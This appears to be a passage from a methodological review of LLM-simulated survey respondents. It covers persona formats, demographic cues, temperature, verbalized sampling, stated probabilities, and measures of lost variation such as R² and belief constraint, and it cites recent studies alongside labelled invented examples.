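Part of the gap between models and people comes from the design, since everyone in a group shared one description. But White personas also shared one description, and they varied far more than the others. The paper defines the scores as average cosine distances, which can't get much above 1 in groups of this size. The published figures must therefore use some other scale, so only their order is safe to rely on.

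### Does a longer description help?

If race dominates a short persona, adding other facts might reduce its influence. In the same audit, average variety rose from 1.62 with race alone to 1.71 with the full profile, compared with 1.91 for people. This modest gain may come just from giving different people different descriptions.

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues found the opposite effect with another measure in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026). They had models answer questions about advertising, website design and lifestyle as many different personas. They averaged the model's internal activity over each persona's answers to get one list of numbers per persona, then calculated the average distance between the lists. A small distance means the model processes the personas similarly. The table compares base models with their fine-tuned versions.

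| Attributes | Qwen 72B, base | Qwen 72B, tuned | Llama 90B, base | Llama 90B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 9.1 | 14.4 | 8.2 | 14.2 |
| + education | 7.1 | 7.6 | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| + decision style | 6.9 | 6.3 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| + background | 6.0 | 5.9 | 5.8 | 6.4 |

Each added attribute drew the personas closer together. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes the effect worse, because the tuned models lost more than half of the original distance between personas. But tuned models keep simple age-and-gender personas much further apart than base models do, so they lost more distance even though both ended with personas about equally far apart.

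Real groups don't behave like this. Let Y be a person's answer on a numerical scale, and A and B two attributes. Then

Var(E[Y | A]) ≤ Var(E[Y | A, B])

The left side is how much average answers vary between groups defined by A, and the right side is how much they vary after B divides those groups further. Dividing women and men by education can increase the variation between group averages or leave it unchanged, but never reduce it. If internal distance tracks opinions, the models are losing information as the researcher adds it. But internal distance may not track opinions, because internal activity also reflects wording and topic, and nobody can read a survey answer directly from these distances.

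The loss came from adding attributes, not from length alone. In the tuned Qwen model, expanding the text from 15 to 2,050 tokens while keeping the attributes fixed changed the distance from 14.6 to 15.4. Some combinations of attributes caused much less loss than others. In one model's political answers, education with gender did well, while political identity with income did badly. The best combinations changed with the model and the task, so a list of them can't replace testing.

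They also tested whether personas could predict which marketing emails people would click. Personas with only age and gender were right 70 per cent of the time, and those with detailed customer profiles 59 per cent. This is weaker evidence against detail than the gap suggests, because the profiles were written by GPT-5.2 and described each campaign's target customers, who naturally resemble one another. Li and colleagues found that model-written detail makes personas more positive, which is another reason not to attribute the lower accuracy to the length of the profiles.

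Other results suggest that which information the researcher adds matters more than how much. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave six open models personas with exactly five attributes, taken from large surveys in the United States and Germany. The attributes could be earlier opinions or habits as well as demographics. Choosing the five that correlated most strongly with the target question matched the overall human answers better than letting a model choose them. Personas worked best on questions that divide people, but the models did better without them on questions where most people agree, probably because a model's usual answer tends to be the majority's.

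Fröhling and colleagues' result favours short descriptions built from relevant facts, but they scored the whole population's answers, so it doesn't show that the spread of answers within racial groups improved. Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, found no clear overall gain from personas with several attributes. They tested two open models on more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs from the US part of the World Values Survey. Results for most questions changed little, but underrepresented groups were among those with the largest distortions.

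There is also support for richer personas. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) cites earlier work in which detailed backstories improved the match to human answers, alongside the evidence of collapse. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile these findings. Personas help when they contain evidence of how people in the target population behave, such as earlier survey answers or interviews with the people a simulation represents. Richer text is not enough by itself, because invented details such as a love of gardening don't provide that evidence.

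A sensible persona therefore starts with the attributes needed to define the groups, plus a few facts that predict answers to similar questions in existing data. For a question about immigration, party probably belongs in the persona despite its poor record in some combinations, but favourite colour does not.

### The same race can lead to opposite conclusions

Even after the attributes are chosen, the cue used to signal them can change the result. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. The prompts asked for medical, legal or salary advice and signalled the user's race through a first name, a label, an earlier conversation or African American dialect.

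In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave clearly opposite results, with the advice favouring Black users under one cue and White users under another. A researcher who used a single cue would have disagreed 32 per cent of the time with the majority of cues about which group the advice favoured.

One reason is that models often don't infer the user's race from the cue. When asked the user's race, Llama and GPT-5.2 identified more than 99 per cent of Black users from labels. From names, Llama identified 5 to 11 per cent and GPT-5.2 identified 9 to 36 per cent, depending on the list of names. From earlier conversations, the figure was less than 2 per cent. OLMo never identified a user as Black from dialect but still treated dialect speakers differently, so failure to infer race isn't the whole explanation. Dialect changes the wording of the question, and the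 model can respond to that wording without inferring race.

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, tested seven models with six identity cues and also found that the choice of cue affects how much groups appear to differ. The number of significant differences between groups, out of 24 possible, ranged from one with names in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) to 20 with labels in the user's message. Answers under different cues were still highly correlated, at 0.91 to 0.96, mostly because some questions get a "yes" whoever asks. Comparisons between groups depend on the small differences that remain.

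Both experiments concern advice to users, where race should usually make no difference. In a survey simulation, the model plays the person and groups are supposed to differ, so the rates of disagreement may not apply there. The recognition figures still suggest that a name may reduce stereotypes partly because the model no longer treats the persona as Black. That would also explain why names didn't improve the match to group opinions on the Pew questions. Wang and colleagues did find that names brought answers closer to those of Black participants, but a generic answer could also be closer to theirs than a stereotyped one.

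### Choosing a format

No format has won often enough to use without a pilot. A builder can run one with a few hundred personas and a handful of questions that real members of each group have already answered:

1. Draw the people once, and write every persona in several formats from the same records. An explicit label, an interview, a name and a short profile of relevant facts make a reasonable set. Use at least ten names per group.
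2. Keep the questions, answer options, model and temperature the same.
3. Ask the model in a separate call what race it infers from each name, and count how often this matches the record.
4. For each format, compare the spread of answers within each group, and the gap between groups, with the human figures.
5. Choose the main format before looking at the study's own questions, then run those questions in every format and publish all the results.

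The table shows an invented pilot that measures trust in the local council on a scale from 1 to 5. Spread is the standard deviation, and the gap is the White average minus the Black average.

| Format | Spread, Black | Spread, White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 1.20 | 1.15 | 0.50 |
| Explicit label | 0.40 | 0.65 | 1.10 |
| Interview | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Name | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
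| Short profile | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The label makes Black personas sound alike and makes the gap between Black and White personas twice as large as the real one. Names give the widest spread among Black personas but almost eliminate the gap, so race probably isn't affecting the model's output. The short profile is the best choice here, although its spread is still about a third too low for Black personas and a quarter too low for White ones.

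Publishing the results from every format matters because a researcher who tries four formats has four chances to find a striking difference. If the short profile gives a gap of 0.6 on a new question and the others give gaps between 0.1 and 0.9, readers need that range as well as the preferred figure. If the sign of the gap changes between formats, readers can't learn from the simulation which group trusts the council more.

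## Drawing answers: temperature, repeated calls and asking for a distribution

Two researchers can put the same question to the same thousand personas, using the same model, and report different results because they collected the answers differently. They might take one answer per persona at a low or higher temperature, request many answers in one response, or ask the model how likely each option is. These methods estimate different quantities, so they fail in different ways.

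### What each method estimates

Let π_i(k) be the probability that the model gives option k when it plays persona i. If each persona answers once, survey answers follow the same rule as filled-in races. At temperature 0, the share of option k is the proportion of personas for whom k is most probable. At temperature 1, its expected share is the average of π_i(k) over the personas. Suppose the model's probability of "agree" is 65 per cent for 800 personas and 55 per cent for the other 200. Then all 1,000 personas agree at temperature 0, and about 63 per cent agree at temperature 1.

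If the researcher asks for probabilities, the model writes a number for each option, and the researcher averages these numbers over the personas. The written numbers may differ from π_i(k). For example, when Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70 per cent of the time, it answered A every time.

When a model gives many answers in one response, each answer depends on the ones before it, so the mix of answers can differ from what the model would give in separate calls.

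| Method | What the totals estimate | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| One answer each, low temperature | how many personas have each option as their most probable answer | minority answers disappear |
| One answer each, higher temperature | the average of the model's probabilities | answers stay narrow if the probabilities are already concentrated |
| Many answers in one response | the mix of answers in a list | the list is too even, or answers influence one another |
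| Stated probabilities | the shares the model writes down | good totals with no individual answers behind them |

### Raising the temperature

A persona with four demographic traits stands for many real people who disagree with one another, so some randomness in its answers is appropriate. But randomness is no substitute for differences between personas. If Y is an answer on a numerical scale, its variance across the simulated population has two parts:

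Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | persona)] + Var(E[Y | persona])

The variance in a simulated population's answers has two parts. The first is how much one persona's answers vary when the researcher repeats the question, averaged over the personas. The second is how much the personas' average answers differ from one another. Raising the temperature mainly increases the first part. At an extremely high temperature, every option becomes equally likely for every persona, and the second part falls to zero.

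*Examining the Robustness of Homogeneity Bias to Hyperparameter Adjustments in GPT-4* (Lee, 2025) tested whether changing the temperature removes homogeneity bias, the tendency to portray members of some groups as more alike than members of others. Lee showed 60 computer-generated faces of Black and White men and women to GPT-4o mini, which wrote 50 short stories about each face at each of five temperatures from 0 to 2. Lee then measured how similar in meaning the stories within each group were.

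The stories became less alike as the temperature rose to 1.5, then more alike again at 2. Stories about women were more alike than stories about men at all five temperatures. Stories about Black people were more alike than stories about White people at every temperature except 2, where the gap reversed. The racial gap shrank as the temperature rose, but a temperature of 2 isn't a practical remedy, since GPT-4 wrote nonsense at 1.4 when Wang and colleagues tested it.

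In *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, Lee and Jeon (2025) tested one possible reason, that models have fewer plausible next words when they write about some groups, such as women. A higher temperature might correct that. They asked six models for stories about the same four groups and measured the entropy of the probabilities for each successive word. Five of the six models wrote more similar stories about women than about men, but entropy didn't differ by gender in any of them. The few racial differences in entropy pointed in different directions. A model can therefore vary its wording equally for two groups and still repeat the same plots more often for one of them. This helps explain why the gap between groups persists, but it doesn't show how much temperature can increase variety overall.

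Both experiments used stories, and the evidence for survey answers is more discouraging. In *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, Özkan (2026) simulated Turkish respondents to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.3. The standard deviation of the answers was about half the human figure at every temperature. Özkan argues that temperature adds variation within each call, while the missing variation is between personas. That can't be the full explanation, because more randomness within calls would also widen the pooled answers. The probabilities were probably too concentrated for temperature to matter much. If a model puts 99.9 per cent on one of two options at a temperature of 1, raising the temperature to 1.3 only lowers that to 99.5 per cent.

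Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, found no clear effect of temperature on accuracy either. Doudkin works at Minds AI Labs, and the paper discloses a commercial interest in simulated panels. In one test, 500 personas reported which of 13 life events had happened to them, at temperatures of 0.2 and 1.0. For each of three models, the average error in the share choosing each option differed by less than half a percentage point between the two temperatures. Repeating the survey with one of the models at the same temperature changed the error by a full percentage point. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, accepted only the default temperature, so builders who use them cannot adjust it.

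### Asking the same persona again

Repeated calls give a more precise estimate of π_i(k), but they don't change π_i(k) itself. If the model gives the same answer for a persona 50 times in a row, another 50 calls will add very little.

The same problem can affect a large panel even when no one meant to repeat a persona. Doudkin's personas had four attributes, so each set of 500 contained only 57 to 120 different descriptions, and identical descriptions nearly always produced the same answer. For a share near 50 per cent, the standard error is 2.2 points with 500 independent answers and 4.6 points with 120. The second figure is closer to such a panel's real precision.

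### Whole questionnaires in one call

Putting several answers in one response is cheaper than making separate calls. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* tested one version of this with GPT-5.4 at a temperature of 1.0. The researchers sent a questionnaire either all at once (fast sampling) or as single questions or small blocks, each in a fresh call (slow sampling). Slow sampling is more common. Of 75 silicon-sampling preprints the researchers reviewed, 66 used slow sampling and 17 used fast sampling, including eight that used both.

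The personas were based on 2,012 Singaporean respondents to the World Values Survey, with 14 demographic traits each. Every persona was run 30 times with each method. The comparison covers eight questions on immigration and 19 on ethics.

| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Time per completed questionnaire | 20 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Tokens per completed questionnaire | 4,000 | 1,450 |
| Average error in a question's mean (human standard deviations) | 0.40 | 0.37 |
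| Share of human spread retained | 24% | 23% |
| Match to human links between answers, immigration | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Match to human links between answers, ethics | 0.57 | 0.69 |

The last two rows are correlations. The researchers measured how strongly each pair of questions was associated in the simulated data and in the human data, then compared the two sets of strengths. A perfect match would score 1.

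Fast sampling was cheaper and slightly more accurate on most measures, but both methods lost about three-quarters of the spread in human answers. On eight questions, neither method produced any measurable variation. For example, the personas all called theft "never justifiable" and agreed that immigration gives people from poor countries a better living. Real Singaporeans were divided on both, especially immigration. On homosexuality, the models retained about two-thirds of the human spread.

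One weakness of the comparison is that the slow method sent all eight immigration questions as a single block, so those answers shared a context in both conditions. Asking each question in its own call might have given a different result.

Fast sampling also differs from asking for many people's answers at once, because each call still contained only one persona. The model could not see earlier respondents' answers, so it could not adjust later ones to spread them out. Letting a model see its earlier answers can make the overall mix more even, as happened when Vo and colleagues repeated a question within one conversation. But the answers are then no longer independent. When Zhao and colleagues requested many pairs of numbers in one response, the combinations were wrong even where the totals looked right.

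### Verbalized sampling, step by step

Zhang and colleagues, who blame raters' taste for typical text for mode collapse, also proposed a remedy. Their method, verbalized sampling, asks the model for several possible responses and a probability for each:

1. The researcher adds an instruction such as "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities" to the original request.
2. The model writes five candidates and puts a number beside each one.
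3. If the task needs a single response, a program picks one of the candidates, either with equal chances or in proportion to the stated probabilities.
4. The researcher repeats the call until there are enough responses.

The reasoning is that a collapsed model still returns the most typical response to any prompt. If the prompt requests one joke about coffee, that response is one particular joke. If it requests a list, the response is a typical list, which contains different jokes in roughly equal numbers. If it requests a distribution, the response should resemble the distribution the model learned before preference training. The researcher can also get more unusual responses by asking for ones with probabilities below, say, 0.1.

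Zhang and colleagues compared single requests, lists and verbalized sampling on several tasks. The first two columns below show how much the outputs differed in meaning (higher is better). The other two come from simulated conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to charity. The model played the potential donor, using a description based on a real participant, and the researchers compared its donations with those of the real participants.

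| Prompt | Variety, poems | Variety, jokes | Gap between donation distributions | Average error per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 11.4 | 30.0 | 0.390 | 0.649 |
| List | 18.3 | 58.8 | 0.287 | 0.638 |
| Verbalized sampling | 21.9 | 62.5 | 0.198 | 0.625 |

Verbalized sampling produced the most varied poems and jokes, but asking for a list achieved about two-thirds of the improvement for poems and nearly nine-tenths for jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found little benefit from asking for probabilities. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 93 per cent of them in its first 100 answers when the prompt only asked for all the answers. Asking for probabilities as well reduced its coverage to 87 per cent and raised Llama 8B's by about one point.

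The donation results matter more for simulation. Verbalized sampling halved the gap in the third column, which is the largest difference between the cumulative distributions of simulated and real donations. The simulated donors as a group therefore gave more realistic amounts. But the average error per conversation fell by only 4 per cent, so the model was hardly better at predicting what a particular person would give.

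In the version shown, the program ignored the stated probabilities and gave each candidate an equal chance of being picked. A version that always requested five candidates and used the probabilities had a larger gap, 0.246. This comparison gives little reason to think the probabilities cause the improvement, though it doesn't isolate their effect, because the two versions also set the number of candidates differently.

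More varied answers aren't always more accurate. When asked to name a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet answered "California" 95 times out of 100. With verbalized sampling, California appeared five times and the responses covered 20 states. Each call requested 20 candidates, so five calls that each returned the same 20 states would give these figures. A list that gives every state equal weight is useful for collecting ideas, but a survey of where Americans live should include far more Californians than Vermonters.

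Özkan found a similar overshoot with survey questions, using verbalized sampling to ask for the probability of every answer option in a single call. In three models, this brought the distribution of answers 7 to 10 percentage points closer to the human one in total variation distance. But the standard deviation rose from about half the human figure to between 1.26 and 1.37 times that figure. An adjustment that kept the mean fixed reduced it to 1.11 times the human figure and slightly improved the match. A researcher needs to know the real spread to choose the size of the adjustment.

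### Forty separate choices against one stated distribution

Özkan's main experiment compares a model's estimate of a population's choices with the choices it makes when playing that population's members. Özkan wrote four scenarios with a fixed set of options. For each scenario, the model estimated what share of the population would choose each option. It then played 40 characters, making one choice for each in a separate call. The characters were drawn from 2,414 Turkish survey respondents and described with their real traits and values. Five repetitions of each scenario produced 20 simulated populations.

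| | Stated distribution | Separate characters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most popular option | 36% | 69% |
| Number of equally popular options with the same entropy | 4.3 | 2.2 |

Özkan counted a population as collapsed if its top share was more than 15 points above the top share in the stated distribution. By that rule, 17 of the 20 populations collapsed. Chance can't explain many of these, because a true share of 36 per cent would vary by only about 8 points in samples of 40.

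The comparison shows that the model is inconsistent, but it can't show which result is closer to real people's choices, because Özkan had no human answers to these scenarios. If 69 per cent of Turks would pick the most popular option, the separate characters' answers would be accurate and the stated distribution would be too flat.

Across a larger set of 16 scenarios, answers tended to converge most where one option looked like the sensible or correct choice. They also converged on matters of taste, where variety would seem natural. In a question about food, 96 per cent of the characters chose the same option.

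In a separate test, Özkan compared the model's predictions with the real result of a past national election. Özkan removed party preference from the survey records and had the model predict votes from people's values. The largest party had won 42.6 per cent of the vote, but 88.0 per cent of the characters chose it. The model's stated distribution was only 5 points from the official result in total variation distance, closer than the respondents' own reports of how they had voted.

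As Özkan points out, that accuracy probably came from memory, because the result was widely published before the model's training ended. In another check, changing a relevant fact in a prompt shifted the average opinion by 1.13 points on a ten-point scale, but changing an irrelevant one shifted it by 1.49. A shift in the stated distribution therefore doesn't prove that the model has inferred how the change would affect people.

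Özkan recommends asking the model once for the distribution of answers, then assigning answers to the characters so that the totals match it and each answer suits the character's profile. This takes one call per scenario, however large the population is, and prevents the characters from all choosing the same option. But the totals can only be as accurate as the stated distribution, and any difference between groups depends on the rule that matches answers to profiles, so a researcher who wants to compare groups has to test that rule separately.

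### Options that nobody chooses

Doudkin's main experiment used questions that let respondents choose more than one option. The central results come from three of these questions, which covered Americans' media use, life events in the United States, and the most important issues facing Germany. Each persona answered every question in two separate calls, choosing a set of options in one and giving each option a probability from 0 to 100 in the other.

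An option has zero coverage if nobody in the simulated population chooses it. The three questions and the models that answered them gave 128 combinations of model and option. Of these, 66 had zero coverage when each persona chose a single answer, compared with none with stated probabilities.

Some of the missing answers were common among real people. In the US survey, 22 per cent of respondents had visited an emergency room, but two of the five models produced nobody who had. In Germany, 23 per cent of people named immigration as a major issue, but the personas from two of the three models never mentioned it. In one German run, the options that no persona chose made up more than half of real respondents' choices.

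When no persona picks an option, this is weaker evidence of collapse if the option is also rare among real people. Suppose 2.5 per cent of real people had a child in the past year, and 120 different personas answer independently at that rate. The chance that none of them reports a child is about 5 per cent. Emergency-room visits are more common, so the chance that none reports a visit is far below one in a billion.

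The prompt's instruction to answer according to what was "typical and plausible" for the persona doesn't seem to explain the missing options. When Doudkin removed it for one question, the number of zeros stayed the same.

The contrast between 66 and zero exaggerates the advantage of stated probabilities, though, because a stated probability avoids zero coverage if it is above zero for just one persona. A model could give an option 5 per cent every time and still never choose it. The average error in the options' shares is a more informative comparison. On the two questions without a limit on the number of choices, stated probabilities reduced this error by 4.5 to 7.3 percentage points in all eight comparisons. They worked best for common options. Across all six questions in the wider study, committed answers were about 4 points more accurate for the rarest third of options, because even a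 small probability is too high for an option that almost nobody chooses.

### A limit of two answers

The German question let people choose at most two of 16 issues. Asking the models to state probabilities made two of the three much less accurate on this question. Real people's choices added up to 192 per cent across the issues, just under the maximum of 200, while the probabilities from Claude Haiku 4.5 added up to 620 per cent and those from GPT-4o mini to 760. Both models gave many issues high probabilities without allowing for the two-choice limit.

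Doudkin corrected this by shrinking each persona's probabilities until they added up to no more than two choices:

new p_k = p_k · min(1, 2 / Σ_j p_j)

For example, if a persona's probabilities add up to 6, each is divided by 3. The correction uses only the survey's rule, so it needs no human answers. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Model | Committed answers | Stated probabilities | After correction |
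|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.3 | 26.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.0 | 35.5 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 11.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |

Doudkin devised the correction after seeing the problem and tested it on only one question with a limit. Still, checking that the probabilities follow the survey's rules is easy and can prevent very large errors. For example, the probabilities for a question that allows exactly one answer should add up to 100 per cent.

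### The same question without personas

Personas may be unnecessary for estimating population shares. Doudkin tested this by asking the same models, without personas, what percentage of the population would choose each option. This no-persona baseline averages the results of 20 identical calls, although a single call was nearly as accurate. The table shows the average error over nine model-question pairs.

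| Method | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Personas, committed answers | 12.4 |
| Personas, stated probabilities | 11.4 |
| Personas, stated probabilities corrected for the limit | 5.3 |
| No personas | 6.3 |

The baseline was more accurate than committed answers in all nine pairs. Corrected probabilities from personas had a lower average error than the baseline but were more accurate in only four of the nine comparisons, so neither method was clearly better. A company that promotes a panel of 500 simulated people by citing its match to published totals should therefore show that the panel is more accurate than this baseline.

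Published totals are also an easy test, because the model may have seen them or similar figures in training. To make the test harder, Doudkin calculated unpublished results for three narrow demographic groups in the US life-events survey. Using the national figures for each group gave an average error of 7.0 points, compared with 7.5 for the baseline and 7.7 for the better of the two persona methods. Adding demographic details made the estimates no more accurate than ignoring them. Three groups and two models are a small sample, but both persona methods were also less accurate than the national figures across a further 30 groups.

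### Why correct shares don't make a simulation

Correct totals can hide wrong combinations of answers, as they can with race and occupation. Suppose 40 of 100 people watch television news and 40 listen to radio news. If the model gives every persona a 40 per cent chance of each, both totals will be right, but drawing the two answers independently would produce about 16 people who do both, even if the real number is 0 or 40.

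This matters for any use that follows individual respondents. An advertiser may want to know how many people who don't watch television news would be reached by a radio campaign, and that number can't be calculated from the two totals. The donation experiment had the same limitation, since the distribution became much better while the results for individuals barely improved.

To test how much the personas contributed, Doudkin drew individual answers at random from their stated probabilities and measured how often each pair of options occurred together. Doudkin then shuffled each option's probabilities among the personas and repeated the test. Shuffling leaves the totals unchanged, but one persona may end up with another's probability of watching television and a third's probability of listening to the radio. If the original personas captured how real people combine these habits, shuffling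 should worsen the match to human data.

For life events, it did so only slightly. For media use, the shuffled answers matched real people better than the originals in all three models. A builder can run the same check on any panel with stated probabilities. If shuffling barely changes the combinations of answers, the individual records contain little information beyond the totals.

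## Measuring lost variation in the answers

Response collapse is obvious when every persona gives the same answer to every question. It is harder to spot when the answers cover the whole scale but everyone in a group agrees, or when the answers to each question look right on their own but no real person gives that combination. No single measure detects all of these faults. The simplest checks need only the simulated answers, and the later ones compare them with answers from real people.

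A small invented survey is enough for the first four checks. In it, ten personas and ten real people, each group with five liberals and five conservatives, rated three statements from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly).

| Statement | Simulated liberals | Simulated conservatives | Real liberals | Real conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I trust the local council | 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1, 3, 4, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 |
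| Taxes should rise | 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 |
| Recycling matters | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 |

### How much of the scale the personas use

The effective number of options measures how concentrated the answers are. If p_c is the share of personas that choose option c, then

E = 1 / Σ_c p_c²

E is 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 5 when five options are equally popular. On the council question, 80 per cent of the personas chose 3, 10 per cent chose 2 and 10 per cent chose 4, so E is 1 / (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 1.5. Unlike the top share, E depends on how the remaining answers are divided.

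Questions that everyone answers alike, such as the one on recycling, should be counted separately because an average over many questions can hide them. Xiao and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, gave the same answer for all 1,144 personas on 17 of 131 moral dilemmas. Its average E across the dilemmas was 1.2. Even on questions where people mostly agree, a thousand real respondents are almost never unanimous, if only because a few misread the question.

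### The spread and what accounts for it

The next check divides the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the real ones. For the council question, the ratio is 0.45 / 1.26, or 0.35, so the personas' answers vary far too little. For the tax question, it is 1.26 / 1.18, or 1.07, which appears to pass the check.

The raw answers about taxes show what is wrong. Nearly all the liberals chose 4 and nearly all the conservatives chose 2, while real people in each camp disagreed among themselves. The share of variance explained by an attribute, R², measures this:

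R² = Σ_g n_g · (ȳ_g − ȳ)² / Σ_i (y_i − ȳ)²

Here y_i is one person's answer, ȳ is the overall average, and group g has n_g members, whose average answer is ȳ_g. Simulated liberals average 4.2 on taxes, simulated conservatives 1.8, and everyone together 3.0. Each group's average is 1.2 from the overall average, so the top of the fraction is 10 × 1.44 = 14.4. The bottom is 16, so R² is 90 per cent. Among the real people, R² is 26 per cent.

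| | Council | Taxes | Recycling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective options, simulated | 1.5 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Effective options, real | 4.2 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Standard deviation, simulated ÷ real | 0.35 | 1.07 | 0 |
| Explained by politics, simulated | 20% | 90% | undefined |
| Explained by politics, real | 10% | 26% | 5% |

Calculating R² doesn't require human data, but interpreting it does, since politics also divides real people on taxes. R² also comes out too high in small samples. If an attribute with k groups has nothing to do with the answers of n people, R² still averages (k − 1)/(n − 1). That is 11 per cent for two groups of five, so the two R² figures for the council question mean very little.

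### Nearly the right spread for the wrong reason

A study using real data closely resembles the invented tax question. For *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built personas from 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona had 31 attributes: the person's country, nine facts about their life, and 21 ratings of personal values such as tradition or caring for nature. Two models answered 15 attitude questions that the respondents had also answered. The researchers then measured how well all 31 attributes together predicted the answers, testing the predictions on people left out of the fitting. The table gives all results as fractions of the variance in the respondents' answers.

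| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Predictable from the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not predictable from the persona | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |

In Gemini's answers, the persona accounts for about three times as much variance as it should, and most of the differences between people with similar profiles are missing. A check on spread alone might miss this because the total variance is close to the human figure.

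The temperature setting doesn't explain the result. Gemini ran at temperature zero, which removes all randomness within a persona, but GPT-5-mini ran at its fixed default setting and had even less unexplained variance. Errors in people's answers don't explain it either. Even if half of the variance in human answers were error, the attributes would explain only 38 per cent of the rest, compared with 70 per cent of the variance in Gemini's answers and 73 per cent in GPT-5-mini's.

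The averages also hide large differences between questions. GPT-5-mini's answers about interest in politics had 13 per cent of the human variance, because 89 per cent of its personas answered "quite interested". Gemini's answers on whether most people can be trusted had a higher standard deviation than people's answers, even though 43 per cent of its personas picked the same number on an 11-point scale and no number was picked by more than 19 per cent of people. Standard deviation depends on how far apart the answers are, so it can be high even when most answers fall on a few widely separated numbers.

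Party alone has a similar effect in US surveys. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three surveys to personas with six demographic and political traits. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much variance among the personas as among people, and the standard deviation within parties was 41 to 91 per cent of the human figure. Between two separate human samples, the ratio of variance explained by party was 1.01 to 1.20. GPT-6.1-Sol, the newest and strongest of the three models, had the most extreme figures, but its strength may not be the reason, because it answered each persona's questions in a single call while the other two models answered them separately.

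A low R² can also be a bad sign. In the moral dilemmas that Xiao and colleagues used, political ideology explained at most 0.5 per cent of the variance in any model's answers. That rules out caricature by party, but Qwen3-4B had a low R² while giving nearly everyone the same answer. The instruction to judge each dilemma as an impartial observer may have contributed. There were no human answers to the dilemmas, so the right R² is unknown.

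### School-test questions

R² also doesn't show the direction of a group difference, so a simulated difference can be plausible in size but the reverse of the real one. *Two-Faced Social Agents* (Suresh, 2025) used 15 personas of school students who differed in family income, parents' education and type of school. Three models answered 28 mathematics questions from the SAT, a US college entrance test, as each student under three levels of stress.

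GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered every question correctly for every student. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, students from poorer families scored 95 per cent and those from richer families 91 per cent. A second run with 45 personas and 54 questions confirmed the gap, and social class explained 15 to 19 per cent of the variance in scores. In real SAT results the richer students do better, so an analyst who saw only the percentage of variance explained might mistake the simulation for a realistic one. Suresh suggests that Claude's training to avoid stereotypes caused the reversal, which is possible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

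The same personas also answered 16 questions about preferences, such as attitudes to risk and choice of college. All three models' answers differed by social class, though on eight of the questions no model showed a significant difference. Suresh concludes that models drop the persona when a question has a correct answer. The perfect scores fit that explanation, but they also can't show group differences that harder questions might have revealed. Either way, varied answers to preference questions are not evidence that answers to test questions will vary, so a builder should run these checks on the kind of question the study will use.

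### Opinions that hang together too tightly

Knowing someone's view on taxes tells you only a little about their view on abortion. Political scientists call the strength of such links constraint, and one way to measure it is with principal components. The first component is the weighted combination of all the answers that captures as much of their variance as possible. In politics it often resembles a left–right scale. If every pair among M questions has the same positive correlation r, its share of the variance is

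share = (1 + (M − 1) · r) / M

With 52 questions, a correlation of 0.1 gives a share of 12 per cent, and a correlation of 0.3 gives 31 per cent.

Barrie and Cerina (2026, *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*) compared personas from 28 models with American respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. Constraint was substantially higher among the personas, as measured by both the first component's share and a measure based on the determinant of the correlation matrix. The determinant is 1 when no two questions are correlated and 0 when the answers to some questions follow exactly from the others.

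Holding the persona's demographic traits constant reduced constraint far more in the models than among people, so much of the excess comes from those traits. If age and race push every answer in the same direction, the answers will correlate. Barrie and Cerina also found that the main dimension was too prominent and that weaker patterns were missing. Such a population may have too few people who are, say, conservative about taxes and liberal about abortion.

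Bang and colleagues found the same excess in questions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and health care for veterans. Their correlations were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strong as among people. Suchecki and Florès report a related figure, the participation ratio, which is roughly the number of independent dimensions in the answers. If λ_i is the variance that component i captures, then

participation ratio = (Σ_i λ_i)² / Σ_i λ_i²

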